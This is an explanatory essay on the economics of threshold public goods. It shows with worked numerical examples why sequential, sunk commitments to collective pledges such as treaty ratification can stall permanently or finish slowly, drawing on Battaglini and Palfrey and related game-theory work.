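# Why collective pledges stall: threshold public goods with sequential commitment

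## What a threshold public good is, and why participants wait

A threshold public good is a benefit that everyone in a group receives if and only if at least a set number of members contribute. Treaties often work this way. The United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, which opened for signature in June 1992, could take effect only after fifty states had ratified it, and a state that stayed out would still share in any climate protection that followed. Ratification takes parliamentary time and causes domestic quarrels with whoever stands to lose, and no government had to go first. Battaglini and Palfrey (2024), in *Dynamic Collective Action and the Power of Large Numbers*, cite an average time to ratification of 810 days; more than a year passed before a quarter of the countries had ratified, and more than two years before half had.

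The convention got its fifty, but suppose the count had stuck at thirty, with each remaining government waiting for another to move or concluding from the silence that the others had no interest. Economists have studied for forty years whether such a process can stop for good even when enough members would gain from its success. They still give different answers, largely because they make different assumptions about what members know about one another and what they can take back.

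### The terms

*Organizing for Collective Action* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024) uses the everyday example of a community that needs volunteers for an event. At least three of its ten members must give up an afternoon, and if they do, the event is worth 0.5 to every member, including the volunteers. Here the group size *n* is 10, the threshold *m* is 3 and the benefit *v* is 0.5. Each member's private cost *c* is what the afternoon is worth to her, between 0 and 1 on the same scale as *v*. Only she knows her cost; the others know only the distribution from which costs are drawn. A member with a cost of 0.3 would volunteer if the event depended on her, but a member with a cost of 0.7 would not, even if he were sure that two others would.

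A member is pivotal when her participation determines whether the group succeeds. Here, that happens when exactly two of the other nine volunteer. Free riding is sharing the benefit while leaving others to contribute. A commitment is sunk if the member contributes at once and cannot recover her contribution if the group falls short. For example, a member who turns up alone at the community centre has lost the afternoon. Discounting means that a benefit counts for less the later it comes. With a discount factor of 0.95 per period, a benefit of 0.5 two periods away counts as about 0.45 today.

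An equilibrium is a set of plans, one for each member, such that no member could do better by changing only her own plan. An equilibrium need not be good for the group, and some of those below are very bad for it.

### One decision, taken by everyone at once

In the simplest version, each member decides once, without seeing what the others do. Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984) analysed this game in *Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods*. Each person either makes a fixed contribution or does not, and the good is provided if enough people contribute. Everyone faces the same cost and everyone knows it, as Nöldeke and Peña (2020) stress when they restate the model in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*. *Private incentives in social dilemmas* (1988) then added preferences that the other players do not precisely know, in that case how altruistic a person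 is. Battaglini and Palfrey give the version relevant here, which has private costs.

Consider what joining achieves. If fewer than *m* − 1 of the others join, a participant pays *c* and the group fails anyway. If *m* or more of the others join, she pays *c* for a benefit that she would have had for nothing. Only when exactly *m* − 1 others join does her own participation bring her *v*. So she joins if

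*c* ≤ *v* × (the chance that exactly *m* − 1 of the other *n* − 1 members join).

The right-hand side is the same for every member, so all members use the same cutoff, joining if their costs are at or below it and staying out otherwise. The chance of being pivotal depends on the cutoff the others use, so in equilibrium the cutoff and that chance must be consistent with each other.

Take the smallest interesting group, with three members of whom two must join, and let costs be uniform between 0 and 1, so that the chance of any one member's cost lying below the cutoff *c* is simply *c*. Exactly one of the two others then joins with probability 2*c*(1 − *c*), and the cutoff must solve

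*c* = *v* × 2*c*(1 − *c*).

Zero is always a solution, since a lone participant accomplishes nothing when the group needs two. Dividing both sides by *c* gives the other solution, *c* = 1 − 1/(2*v*), which is positive only if *v* exceeds 0.5. For any benefit up to 0.5, nobody joins, not even a member whose cost is a hundredth of the benefit. When *v* is exactly 0.5, for example, the member at the cutoff expects to gain *c*(1 − *c*) from joining, which is always less than her cost, *c*. She therefore stays out, and the same is true at every lower cutoff above zero.

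Above 0.5 things improve, though by less than one might hope:

| Benefit *v* | Cutoff | Chance that at least two join | Chance that exactly one joins, and pays for nothing | Chance that at least two members have costs below *v* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.17 | 7% | 35% | 65% |
| 0.8 | 0.375 | 32% | 44% | 90% |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 42% | 41% | 97% |

The last column gives the chance that the group contains two members who would each pay if paying secured the benefit. When the benefit is 0.8, nine in ten groups contain such a pair, but about three in ten succeed. One member pays alone more often than the group succeeds.

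The community event does even worse if costs there are also uniform. Nobody volunteers, because the expected gain of the member at the cutoff is at most about 88 per cent of her cost, whatever the cutoff. Yet the chance that at least three of the ten have costs below 0.5 is about 95 per cent. If the three-member group doubles to six and keeps its two-thirds requirement, four must join, and the equation has no positive solution for any benefit below the highest possible cost. More generally, Battaglini and Palfrey prove that when the threshold is a fixed share of the group, no member of an unorganised group joins once the group exceeds some finite size.

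These bleak numbers rest on the questionable assumption that members with the same cost behave alike. Suppose instead that everyone expects two particular members of the three to pay. Each is then certain to be pivotal if the other pays, so with known costs below *v* both will pay. Palfrey and Rosenthal found that it is always an equilibrium of their game for exactly the required number of members to contribute. But strangers who decide simultaneously have no way to settle which two will pay, and a group that can settle it already has some organisation. *Testing for Effects of Cheap Talk in a Public Goods Game* (Palfrey and Rosenthal, 1991) reports an experiment in which players decided simultaneously, in a three-person game with a threshold of two and privately known endowments, and the data strongly supported the symmetric prediction.

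### What time adds

Almost no real pledges require everyone to decide at the same time. Governments ratify treaties over years, and fund drives stay open for weeks. Participants can see who has already committed, and this affects their own decision more than one might expect.

In the earlier example, three members each had a benefit of 0.5 and nobody joined. If one of them instead commits publicly before the other two make a single simultaneous decision, the group needs only one more. Ignoring discounting, each of the remaining two joins if her cost is at most 0.5 times the probability that the other stays out. This gives *c* = 0.5(1 − *c*), so the cutoff is one third. At least one of them joins with probability 5/9, which makes the first commitment worth 0.5 × 5/9, or about 0.28, to the member who makes it. If her cost is 0.2, she gains on average by going first. But with probability 4/9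 nobody follows, and she is a stranded first mover, who has borne the cost of committing in a process that goes no further.

The general version of Battaglini and Palfrey's dynamic model has an unlimited number of periods. In each period, every uncommitted member decides whether to join. A member who joins pays her cost immediately and cannot take it back. Everyone then sees how many have joined, and the game ends when the total reaches *m*. Members with costs up to the current cutoff join, and the rest wait. In every equilibrium of this game, the probability of success is positive, whereas in the one-shot game it is often zero. A member with a low enough cost is willing to start because her commitment reduces the number of members still needed.

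Giving members time to join also does harm. A member who can join tomorrow, after seeing what the others do, has less reason to join today, and the others are making the same calculation about her.

### Three causes of delay

Participants wait for three different reasons, one of which is free riding, and each has a different remedy.

When only one commitment is still missing, free riding is the only reason to wait. A member knows the goal is within reach but would prefer someone else to commit. Suppose the benefit is 0.8, her cost is 0.4 and the discount factor is 0.95. If she joins now, she nets 0.4 for certain. If she waits one period and then joins only if nobody else has, she gets 0.8 if someone else joins and 0.38 otherwise. A one-in-twenty chance that someone else will join is enough to make waiting the better choice.

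Fear of paying for nothing is distinct from free riding. If the threshold equals the size of the group, nobody can free ride, because the good is provided only if everyone contributes. A member may still hold back, since her contribution buys nothing unless everyone else pays too, and each of the others may be holding back for the same reason. She would pay willingly if she were sure of them. Refunding contributions if the threshold isn't met would address this fear. In the 1984 game, Palfrey and Rosenthal found that for every mixed-strategy equilibrium without refunds (one in which members join with some probability), there is an equilibrium with refunds that has a higher expected number of contributors.

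The mix of the two motives depends on the threshold. In *Similarity of Information and Collective Action*, Basak, Deb and Kuvalekar (2024) model a two-partner project in which one partner's effort alone may or may not be enough. Free riding is the main obstacle when one partner's effort will probably be enough, and coordination is the main obstacle when the project needs both. If one partner learns that the other probably sees the project as she does, and will therefore probably work, she has more reason to work when the project needs both and less when it needs only one. Basak and colleagues connect this with two field findings that look contradictory. In Russian cities, shared access to one social network was associated with more protest, while in a Hong Kong experiment, people who learned of others' plans to protest were more tempted to stay home.

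Members are uncertain about each other's costs only when costs are private, and this uncertainty makes the other two motives harder to discern. Suppose costs are uniform between 0 and 1, the benefit is 0.5, and everyone with a cost up to 0.2 joins in the first period. At the start, any given member has an even chance of having a cost below the benefit. If she doesn't join in the first period, her cost must lie between 0.2 and 1, and the chance that it is below 0.5 drops to 37.5 per cent. It falls again if she lets another period pass. Other members cannot tell whether she is procrastinating or will never join, and Battaglini and Palfrey attribute the special difficulty of the dynamic problem to this ambiguity. New participants have the opposite effect on hopes of success, because each reduces the number still needed. Whether the remaining members grow more or less hopeful depends on whether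 people join fast enough to outweigh the discouragement from those who have not.

### Four views of how the waiting ends

Battaglini and Palfrey argue that a pledge can stall permanently short of its threshold even when enough members would gain from success. The older literature they review mostly holds that waiting slows joint projects but seldom makes them fail. A third view is that early contributors bring the others along. Chang (2020), in *Should the Talk be Cheap in Contribution Games?*, finds that when a group can exclude non-payers from the good, the members who value it most contribute early to induce the rest to follow. A fourth view is that pledges stall because they are badly drafted, and that a rule under which nobody pays until enough members have signed removes the risk.

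Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides have different situations in mind. One difference is whether costs are private. If everybody knows that enough members have costs below the benefit, members who stay silent can only be procrastinating, and the case for eventual success is much stronger. Another is whether commitments are sunk, since a first mover can be stranded only if they are. A third is the size of the steps. The models above offer an all-or-nothing choice, but a member who can contribute in small instalments risks only the latest one, and can stop if the others do not match it.

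The last difference is whether outsiders can undo the benefit. In every game described so far, the benefit is safe once *m* members have joined, whatever the remaining *n* − *m* do. That assumption is reasonable for a community event but much less so for a promise of restraint. Those who stay out may do more of what the signatories have given up, in which case the group would reach the threshold and still receive less than *v*, or nothing.

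## The view that pledges can halt for good

The argument for permanent failure comes from the dynamic model that Battaglini and Palfrey circulated in May 2024 and revised that September. Commitments in the model are public and sunk. A group's state at any moment consists of *k*, the number of commitments still missing, and *l*, the lowest cost that any uncommitted member can have. If everyone with a cost up to a cutoff of 0.2 would have joined by now, the remaining members must have costs above 0.2, so *l* is 0.2. A group starts with *k* equal to *m* and *l* equal to zero. Each new commitment lowers *k*, and *l* rises with the cutoff.

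Battaglini and Palfrey study equilibria in which members with the same cost behave alike, and they prove that in all of these each member decides whether to join by comparing her cost with a cutoff. An extra 0.1 of cost takes the full 0.1 off what a member gets by joining today, but less off what she gets by waiting, since she would then bear the cost later, or never if enough others join. So if a member with a cost of 0.2 is indifferent, everybody with a lower cost joins and everybody with a higher cost waits. The cutoff never falls over time, and it always stays below *v*, because nobody joins at a cost greater than what success is worth to her. Whether a pledge can halt for good depends on whether the cutoff approaches *v* or stops short of it.

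The discount factor between one period and the next is *δ* = e^(−*γ*Δ), where the discount rate *γ* measures the members' impatience and Δ is the length of a period. When periods are very short, *δ* is close to 1 because little time passes between chances to join.

### One volunteer missing

When a group needs only one more commitment, the members who have not yet committed enter what economists call a war of attrition, in which each waits in the hope that another will commit first. Bliss and Nalebuff analysed this contest in *Dragon Slaying and Ballroom Dancing* (1984), where the dragon represents a task that needs only one volunteer. Their model uses continuous time and privately known costs. Battaglini and Palfrey solve a version with separate periods and build the rest of their analysis on it.

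A member who joins now ends the game and nets *v* − *c*. If she waits one period, somebody else may end it for her. Let *p* be the chance that none of the other uncommitted members joins in the current period. The member at the cutoff must be indifferent, so her cost solves

*v* − *c* = *v*(1 − *p*) + *δp*(*v* − *c*).

The right-hand side is what she gets by waiting one period and then joining if she still has to. With two uncommitted members, a benefit of 0.5, costs uniform between 0 and 1, and a discount factor of 0.95, the equation gives a first cutoff of 0.127. A member with exactly that cost nets 0.373 by joining. If she waits, she has a 12.7 per cent chance of getting 0.5 for nothing and an 87.3 per cent chance of netting 0.373 one period late, which is also worth 0.373 on average after discounting. If neither member joins, the cutoff rises to 0.19, then to 0.24, 0.27 and 0.29, and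 reaches 0.37 by the tenth period. It continues to rise after that, by smaller and smaller amounts.

Pledges cannot stop for good when the group needs one more volunteer and at least one remaining member has a cost below *v*. If the cutoff stuck at 0.4, a member with a cost of 0.41 would know that nobody else was ever going to join. She would gain nothing by waiting and 0.09 by joining, so she would join, which contradicts the assumption that the cutoff had stuck. The same reasoning rules out a permanent stop at any cutoff below *v*, so the group succeeds in finite time and the only waste is the delay.

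Battaglini and Palfrey show that adding potential volunteers makes success more likely by any given period and leaves no member worse off, whatever her cost. Every cutoff falls, since each member has more people to leave the job to, but the larger pool more than makes up for this extra reluctance.

Shorter periods also lower the cutoffs, and here no larger pool offsets this, so success takes more periods, though less is lost in each. Welfare can therefore rise or fall. Some loss remains even in the limit of very short periods. If every member has a high cost, the group has to wait until the cutoff rises to the lowest of those costs, and checking more often in the meantime gives members no information they could use to speed things up.

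### Two or more missing

When the group needs two more commitments, a member who joins brings it one step closer but doesn't end the game. Her benefit from joining then depends on what the others do next. Let *Q*(*l*) be the expected discounted benefit to someone who has already committed, when *k* − 1 commitments are missing and every uncommitted member has a cost of at least *l*. Her own cost doesn't enter into *Q*, since she has already incurred it and cannot recover it.

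Consider the cheapest member still out, whose cost is *l* itself, and suppose she expects nobody else to move before she does. If she stays put, she gets nothing. If she joins, she pays *l* today and from the next period holds a position worth *Q*(*l*). She therefore stays put if

*δQ*(*l*) ≤ *l*.

This is the stall condition. If the remaining member with the lowest cost will not move alone, no other member will either, since moving would put them in the same position at a higher cost. Nobody joins and nobody learns anything, so the next period has the same *k* and *l*, and again nobody joins. The process therefore stops permanently after a single period in which no member is willing to move. Battaglini and Palfrey describe such a process as stopping "cold turkey".

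A stall in this sense differs from a temporary pause in commitments. During a pause, the cutoff still rises, and anyone with a cost between the old cutoff and the new one would join, but nobody happens to have such a cost. The game then continues. The two look the same from the outside, but a member who knows the equilibrium can tell them apart, even though she cannot see the costs of those who haven't committed.

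The condition is necessary for a stall because, when *δQ*(*l*) exceeds *l*, the lowest-cost member gains by moving even if she expects to move alone. It is not always sufficient. The game can have several equilibria, and in principle members who would each refuse to move alone might still move if each expected others to move in the same period.

When only one volunteer is missing, a member who despairs of the others can make the pledge herself and collect *v* − *c*. When two are missing, her pledge alone is not enough. Holding out also does her no harm in itself, whereas in the usual war of attrition the contestants lose something in every period they refuse to give in, so the contest eventually ends. Battaglini and Palfrey contrast their result with Bulow and Klemperer's *The Generalized War of Attrition* (1999), where several players must give in, but each loses something by staying in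 the contest and knows what she will get by leaving. Those contests always end efficiently. In a pledge drive, silence hurts a member only by delaying success, so a member who has stopped expecting success loses nothing by staying silent.

### Why success and stalling are both always possible

Battaglini and Palfrey prove that this is a general feature of the game. Their theorem covers every group of more than two members in which the threshold is more than one and less than the whole group, and the highest possible cost exceeds *v*, so some members may be unwilling to contribute even if their contribution would reach the threshold. In every equilibrium, success and stalling both have positive probability.

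The proof that success is possible works by induction on the number of missing volunteers. When one is missing, members with low costs join, so a person who has already joined can expect some benefit, and *Q* is positive at the start of the game. When two are missing, a member whose cost is close to zero gives up almost nothing to reach that position, so she joins even if she expects to be the only one. Having joined a group with two still missing therefore has positive value, which gives a member with a very low cost a reason to join when three are missing, and so on up to *m*.

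For the other half, suppose a group could never stall. Then the cutoff would have to climb towards *v* for as long as nobody joined. But by the time it came close to *v*, almost everyone left would have a cost above *v* and would never join. A member who moved at that point would incur a cost of nearly *v* for a position worth almost nothing. She would refuse, so the cutoff could not have got that far. The value of moving first must therefore drop below its cost at some point before the cutoff reaches *v*, and members whose costs lie beyond that point never move first.

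Silence discourages pledging through *Q*, since each period without a pledge makes it less likely that anyone is left to follow a first mover. Battaglini and Palfrey therefore expect early participation to encourage more participation and a slow start to lower expectations. In the model, expectations fall because people draw rational inferences from the silence, not because they panic or lose heart.

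A group can therefore contain enough willing members and still fail. When one volunteer is needed, the chance of success equals the chance that the group contains a member with a cost below *v*. When more are needed, the chance of success is strictly lower than the chance that the group contains *m* such members. The theorem establishes only that the gap is positive, so it could be as small as one in a million. Battaglini and Palfrey call the equilibrium intractable even for groups of moderate size, because members' actions depend on the whole history and there may be several equilibria. A group of three is much easier to solve, and it shows how much is lost when pledges stall.

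### Three members, of whom two must join

The smallest case the theorem covers can be solved by hand if the periods are very short. The figures in this example are calculated from Battaglini and Palfrey's equations and do not appear in their paper. The group has three members, two of whom must join. Costs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the benefit is 0.5. In the one-shot game, nobody in this group ever joins.

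Start at the end, with one member committed and two still out. At any moment there is a cutoff *c*, and the member at the cutoff weighs two things. Holding out a little longer delays a net gain of *v* − *c*, which costs her *γ*(*v* − *c*) per unit of time. Against that, the other member may join in the meantime and save her *c*. If the cutoff is rising at a rate *r*, the other joins at a rate *r*/(1 − *c*), because his cost is uniform between *c* and 1. Setting *γ*(*v* − *c*) equal to *cr*/(1 − *c*) gives the speed at which the cutoff climbs:

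*r* = *γ*(*v* − *c*)(1 − *c*)/*c*.

The cutoff rises quickly at first and very slowly near *v*. With a discount rate of 5 per cent a month and the first commitment made at the outset, it reaches 0.25 in a little over two months and 0.4 in about a year, but takes more than four years to reach 0.49. A member with a cost of 0.49 gains so little from success that she is willing to wait a very long time to see whether the other member will pay.

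What is it worth to be the one who has already committed? She receives 0.5 when the first of the other two joins. Suppose the lowest remaining cost is *l* when she moves. The chance that the first of them joins as the cutoff passes *c* has density 2(1 − *c*)/(1 − *l*)². By then, discounting has shrunk the benefit by a factor that follows from the speed of the climb, namely (0.5 − *c*)/(0.5 − *l*) × ((1 − *l*)/(1 − *c*))². Multiplying the density, the factor and the benefit, and adding up over all *c* from *l* to 0.5, gives

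*Q*(*l*) = 1 − 0.5 ln(2(1 − *l*))/(0.5 − *l*).

More patient members mind a delay less, but they also hold out longer. When periods are very short, these two effects cancel exactly, so the result does not depend on the discount rate and patience does not help the first mover.

| Lowest remaining cost *l* | Chance that at least one of the other two has a cost below 0.5 | Value *Q* of having moved first | Net gain from moving first at cost *l* |
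|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 0.307 | 0.307 |
| 0.1 | 69% | 0.265 | 0.165 |
| 0.2 | 61% | 0.217 | 0.017 |
| 0.211 | 60% | 0.211 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 49% | 0.159 | −0.141 |

When periods are very short, *δ* is practically 1 and the stall condition becomes *Q*(*l*) ≤ *l*. The two sides are equal when *l* is about 0.211 (see the table). Members with costs below that will move first if they have to, but those with higher costs never will, although many of them would gladly make the last pledge needed.

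In this example, several members cannot carry the group past this point by moving together. When periods are very short, a member who thinks two others are about to move can wait an instant to see what they do. If exactly one of them moves, she can still complete the pair, having lost practically nothing by waiting. If both move, she saves her cost, and if neither does, she avoids being the only one to commit. Since waiting is never worse and sometimes better, simultaneous commitments cannot be part of an equilibrium.

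Nobody moves if all three costs are above 0.211, which happens with probability 0.789³, or 49.1 per cent. One member is stranded if her cost is below 0.211 and both of the others have costs above 0.5, which happens with probability 3 × 0.211 × 0.5², or 15.8 per cent. In the remaining 35.0 per cent of groups, one member moves first and another follows, so the group succeeds. (The figures do not sum to 100 because of rounding.) Half of all groups contain at least two members with costs below 0.5 and so could succeed, but three in ten of these never start because nobody moves first.

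Suppose a group's three members have costs of 0.15, 0.35 and 0.7, and the discount rate is still 5 per cent a month. The member with the lowest cost commits after about five weeks, and the second follows about six months later. If the costs are instead 0.25, 0.3 and 0.7, the two members with the lowest costs would each gain at least 0.2 if both paid, and their total cost would be 0.55, only slightly more than the 0.5 in the first group, yet neither ever commits. In a third group, with costs of 0.15, 0.6 and 0.7, the member with the lowest cost commits at the same time as in the first group but loses what she paid.

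The 35 per cent figure is a large improvement on the one-shot game, and the improvement comes from giving members more time. Extra time also makes it safer to commit first. If the other two had only one simultaneous decision after an early commitment, the first mover would be stranded four times in nine. With unlimited time, a member who commits at the very start is stranded one time in four, because anyone with a cost below 0.5 eventually joins. Her risk rises the longer she waits to commit, reaching 39 per cent by the time the cutoff is 0.2.

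Two things hold down *Q*: the wait for the last volunteer and, to a greater extent, the first mover's ignorance of whether anyone is there to follow her. At the point where first moves stop, she still has a 60 per cent chance of seeing the group succeed. If success came at once, that chance would be worth 0.30 to her, well above her cost of 0.211. The wait removes the difference. If the last volunteer, when there was one, came forward immediately, first moves would continue up to a cost of about 0.27, and 41 per cent of groups would succeed, which is more than 35 but still well short of 50. The remaining gap is due to that ignorance alone.

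### When everyone is known to be willing

Battaglini and Palfrey test whether the stall depends on having people who would never contribute. In an extension, they rule out such people by assuming that *v* is at least 1, the highest possible cost in their model.

If the members can settle which *m* of them will contribute, the problem disappears, as it does in the one-shot game. If they cannot, it remains in a milder form. Battaglini and Palfrey show that success is certain in every equilibrium when the benefit exceeds a critical value, which is strictly above the highest cost. At or below that value, at least one equilibrium includes a chance of stalling, even though every member would contribute if the outcome depended on her.

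The three-member group shows how this can happen. Suppose the benefit is 1.5 and long silence has revealed that all three costs are close to 1. If one member commits, either of the other two would gain 0.5 by finishing the job, so one of them eventually will. But each would gain 1.5 if the other did it, so both delay. On average, the delay is long enough to reduce the present value of the first mover's benefit to 0.75, which is less than her cost of nearly 1. No one therefore commits first, even though the others would be certain to finish the job eventually.

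Such cases are rare, however. When periods are very short, no member with a cost above about 0.53 moves first if the benefit is 1, and none with a cost above about 0.86 does if the benefit is 1.5. The group fails only if all three members have costs above that point, which happens in about one group in ten at a benefit of 1 and about one in four hundred at 1.5. At a benefit of 0.5, the failure rate is 65 per cent, counting groups in which a first mover is stranded. So a group can stall even when every member is willing, but most failures in this small group come from members not knowing who is willing.

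Battaglini and Palfrey claim that the benefit must be at least twice the highest cost to rule out a stall altogether, whatever the size of the group, the threshold, the members' patience or the length of the periods. This claim looks too strong. Their proof assumes that a lone first mover's position is worth no more than *v* − *l*, which is what the remaining member with the lowest cost could secure by meeting the threshold. The assumption fails in the three-member group when periods are very short. The first mover benefits if either of the other two joins, while each of those two can hope only for the other to join, so the first mover's position can be worth more than theirs. The full calculation gives a critical benefit of 1 + 1/√2, or about 1.71. This is still far above the highest cost, so the qualitative result holds, but the factor of two needs a restriction that the paper does not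 state.

That would not be unusual in a paper at this stage. The National Bureau of Economic Research circulates its working papers without peer review, and EconPapers' *Details about Marco Battaglini* lists no journal version of this one. The theorem on stalls when some members may be unwilling does not depend on the disputed step, and it agrees with the three-member calculation.

Long gaps between opportunities to commit make pledges more likely to stall. Battaglini and Palfrey show that the critical benefit grows without limit as the periods lengthen. A first mover must wait at least one full period before anyone can respond to her, and if the period is long enough, even certain success afterward is not worth her cost today. The interval between meetings is therefore itself an obstacle for a group that meets once every few years to see who has signed.

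### What the model leaves out

The model treats members as interchangeable. Each commitment counts for one, everyone values success equally, and all costs come from the same distribution. Real groups usually contain someone who cares more than the rest. Suppose one of the three members in the example were known to value success at 1 instead of 0.5. If she committed at the outset, the other two would play the same waiting game as before, and her position would be worth 0.61 instead of 0.31. She would therefore start the process at costs that would keep an ordinary member from ever going first. But if a group needs one particular member and that member has a high cost, having many other willing members helps little.

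Members also cannot talk, so they learn about one another only from who has joined. In the group with costs of 0.25, 0.3 and 0.7, one honest conversation would be enough, since the two members with the lowest costs would learn that they could safely contribute together. But each member would prefer to claim a high cost and let the others contribute. In *Organizing for Collective Action*, Battaglini and Palfrey examine groups in which members report their costs and an organisation asks some of them to contribute, under rules that give nobody a reason to lie or ignore the request. For groups of finite size, the best such rules bring substantial gains over an unorganised group. Success is still not certain, because the rules must sometimes let the group fail to keep members truthful.

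The main model also assumes that everyone knows the distribution of costs, so members learn from a quiet period only about the particular people who kept quiet. In practice, a government that watches others fail to ratify may conclude that ratification is harder than anyone thought. Battaglini and Palfrey sketch a version with two possible distributions, one with generally higher costs, in which each member also treats her own cost as a clue to the others'. They work it out only for the case where one more volunteer is needed, and there the cutoff still rises to *v*. They say that the method extends to higher thresholds but do not calculate the results. Silence would presumably be even more discouraging in those cases, since it would suggest that everyone's costs are higher.

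The exact threshold matters less. The equilibrium has much the same structure if nobody knows how many commitments are enough, so that each one beyond a certain number only raises the chance of success. Battaglini and Palfrey also let the losses from failure grow over time, as they could for an environmental problem that worsens while governments delay. They again analyze only the case where one more volunteer is needed. Growing losses give her a stronger reason to act, because each period she waits exposes her to a larger loss.

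The final assumption is that nobody can withdraw. The first member to commit therefore bears the full loss if nobody follows, but her commitment also gives others a reason to follow, because it permanently reduces the number still needed by one. If she could withdraw and recover her contribution, she would risk less by going first. But a second member would then have to consider whether she might withdraw before he had contributed, so her commitment would do less to persuade him.

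## The view that pledges are slow but finish

A member who cannot take back what she has paid can still limit her risk by paying a little at a time. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagines two parties who are each willing to send a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays second has a reason to keep the money, and because both can foresee this, they may never reach an agreement. Suppose instead that each splits the million into a hundred payments of ten thousand dollars and they take turns. Each now risks only ten thousand at a time, and either can stop as soon as the other misses a payment. Schelling calls this keeping the other "on short tether". Splitting the payments also makes the first one fairly safe, because both can see how much a cheat would lose.

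The party due to make the hundredth payment loses nothing by keeping the money, because no payment follows. If the other party expects this, it has no reason to make its own last payment, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier payment, back to the first. Schelling does not work out how the series should end. A threshold project has an advantage over a pair of charitable gifts, because the last payment itself brings the benefit. How much of a project can that final reward support?

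### Two partners taking turns

Admati and Perry (1991), in *Joint Projects without Commitment*, study two partners who take turns contributing until they have covered the project's cost. Contributions are sunk when made, and neither partner has private information. The game has only one equilibrium path, which can be found by working backwards from the last payment.

This simplified example uses invented figures. The finished project is worth 100 to each partner, and the discount factor is 0.8 per turn. If 20 is still missing, the partner whose turn it is can contribute it now and net 80. If she waits and her partner finishes, she gets 100 one turn late, which is also worth 80. So she will finish when 20 or less is missing, but if more is missing, she would rather leave the last 20 to him.

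Now suppose 48.8 is missing. If she pays 28.8, her partner will pay the last 20 on his turn, and she nets 80 − 28.8 = 51.2. If she waits, he will find himself in her present position and pay the 28.8, after which she will pay the last 20. That gives her 80 two turns from now, again worth 51.2. Above 48.8 she therefore leaves the second-last payment to him as well. (Paying all 48.8 at once would also net 51.2. Assume that she splits the bill in such cases, as she would if large sums were slightly harder to raise than small ones.)

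The partners can raise at most 67.2 in three payments, 79.0 in four and 86.6 in five. Each extra payment adds less than the one before, and the total never passes 100.

A project costing 60 thus takes three payments, of 11.2, 28.8 and 20. The partners finish it two turns late, and the delay and the order of payment reduce their joint gain to about 81, from the 140 they could have had by paying at once. A project costing 95 takes eight payments. A project costing 120 never starts, although it would be worth 200 to the pair, because one partner would have to make the payment that brings the missing amount below 100, and that payment plus her later ones would exceed the project's value to her.

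In this version, two partners complete only projects that one of them would be willing to complete alone. Patience does not raise this limit. Taking turns more often does not remove the delay either, because each partner responds by paying less per turn. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, the project costing 60 takes about nine years even if the partners can pay every day.

This result counts against the view that pledges finish late, and Admati and Perry conclude that socially desirable projects may not be completed. But in their setting, no first mover is left with an unfinished project. The benefit comes only at completion and everybody can foresee the outcome, so nobody pays into a project that will stop. The partners therefore either never begin or eventually finish. Admati and Perry also find that the outcome is efficient if partners bear their costs only once their commitments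 cover the whole project, an idea related to conditional pledges.

### Many contributors and the threat to stop

The strict order of turns causes much of the harm. Suppose both partners in the project costing 120 can pay in the same round, and each expects the other to pay 60. The project then needs both payments to finish that round, and each partner nets 40. A partner who held back would get a gain worth only 32 today, because the other could leave the missing 60 to her and she would pay it a round later. So both pay immediately. But it is also an equilibrium for neither ever to pay, since neither would pay the full 120 alone. Whether the project succeeds depends on which of the two outcomes the partners expect.

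In *Dynamic Voluntary Contribution to a Public Project*, Marx and Matthews (2000) let any number of players contribute any amount in any round before a deadline. The players know one another's preferences but observe only the total paid in each round. A partly finished project already yields some benefit, and completing it may add an extra jump. If the players have similar preferences, the horizon is long, and either the players are patient or the rounds are short, then in some equilibria they essentially complete the project. In some of these equilibria, the time to completion approaches zero as the rounds get shorter.

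The contributors keep going because they expect everyone to stop if the total falls behind schedule. For example, two partners might be filling a fund of 100 units. Each unit in the fund is worth 0.6 to each of them, so a partner loses 0.4 on every unit she pays in, while the pair together gains 0.2. Each partner gets a further 12 if the fund is filled. If they have only one round, the plan of paying 50 each fails, because a partner would lose 20 on her payment to gain the 12 from filling the fund.

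The plan works with two rounds of 25 each. In the second round, each partner loses 10 on her payment and gains 12 from completion. In the first, she also loses 10, but her payment allows the second round to happen. That round is worth 17 to her: 15 from her partner's payment plus 12 from completion, minus the 10 she loses on her own. At a discount factor of 0.9, it is worth 15.3 in the first round. If either partner pays too little in the first round, both stop. Neither has a reason to resume paying, because at least 50 would still be missing, and a partner who paid it alone would lose at least 20 to gain 12.

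The partners need patience, with a discount factor of at least 0.59 in this example, because the reward for paying now comes later. The jump of 12 solves the problem of Schelling's hundredth payment by making the last instalment worth paying for its own sake, provided it is small enough. Without the jump, nobody pays in the second round, so nobody pays in the first either.

Partners can do without the jump only if there is no final round. Lockwood and Thomas (1999), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, solve that case for two players. With the same benefit of 0.6 per unit and a discount factor of 0.9, the best the pair can do is pay 13.0 each in the first round, then 9.6, then 7.1 and so on. Each partner's next payment exactly covers the other's loss on the previous one. The fund is 95 per cent full after ten rounds but never quite fills. At a discount factor of two-thirds or less, nobody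 pays anything in any equilibrium.

### Steps that nobody can reverse

Schelling's parties could punish a missed payment only by making no further payments of their own. Lockwood and Thomas study the effects of that restriction in a game where two players each choose a level of cooperation that can rise but never fall. Cooperation hurts the player who provides it and helps the other. Because neither player can undo earlier steps, neither can threaten to end cooperation entirely, only to withhold further increases.

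The players therefore cannot go straight to full cooperation, since neither would have anything left to withhold. Lockwood and Thomas prove that in any equilibrium with some cooperation, the players keep raising it but do not reach the full level in finite time. If the gains from cooperation taper off smoothly, they do not even approach that level. Near full cooperation, another joint step brings each player almost nothing, while what a player gains by skipping their own step does not shrink. The shortfall disappears only in the limit as the players become perfectly patient.

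Their examples include two firms in a shrinking market that would both profit if both scrapped capacity. Suppose demand falls by a tenth, the discount factor is 0.9, and keeping or scrapping capacity costs almost nothing. Their formula then implies that the firms make only about 77 per cent of the cut that would maximise their joint profit, however long they have. In another example, nuclear disarmament, each country would like the other to destroy its weapons first, so they disarm in stages and may both still be partly armed when the process ends.

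A large reward at the end led the two partners to fill their fund, but Lockwood and Thomas note a case in which such a reward does not work. If each player benefits only from the other's cooperation, a jump in benefit at full cooperation makes no difference, however patient the players are. A player gains nothing from her own last step, and by then the other has nothing further to offer in return. In a threshold public good, the member who makes the last contribution receives the benefit herself, so the optimistic result applies more readily to shared projects than to exchanges of restraint.

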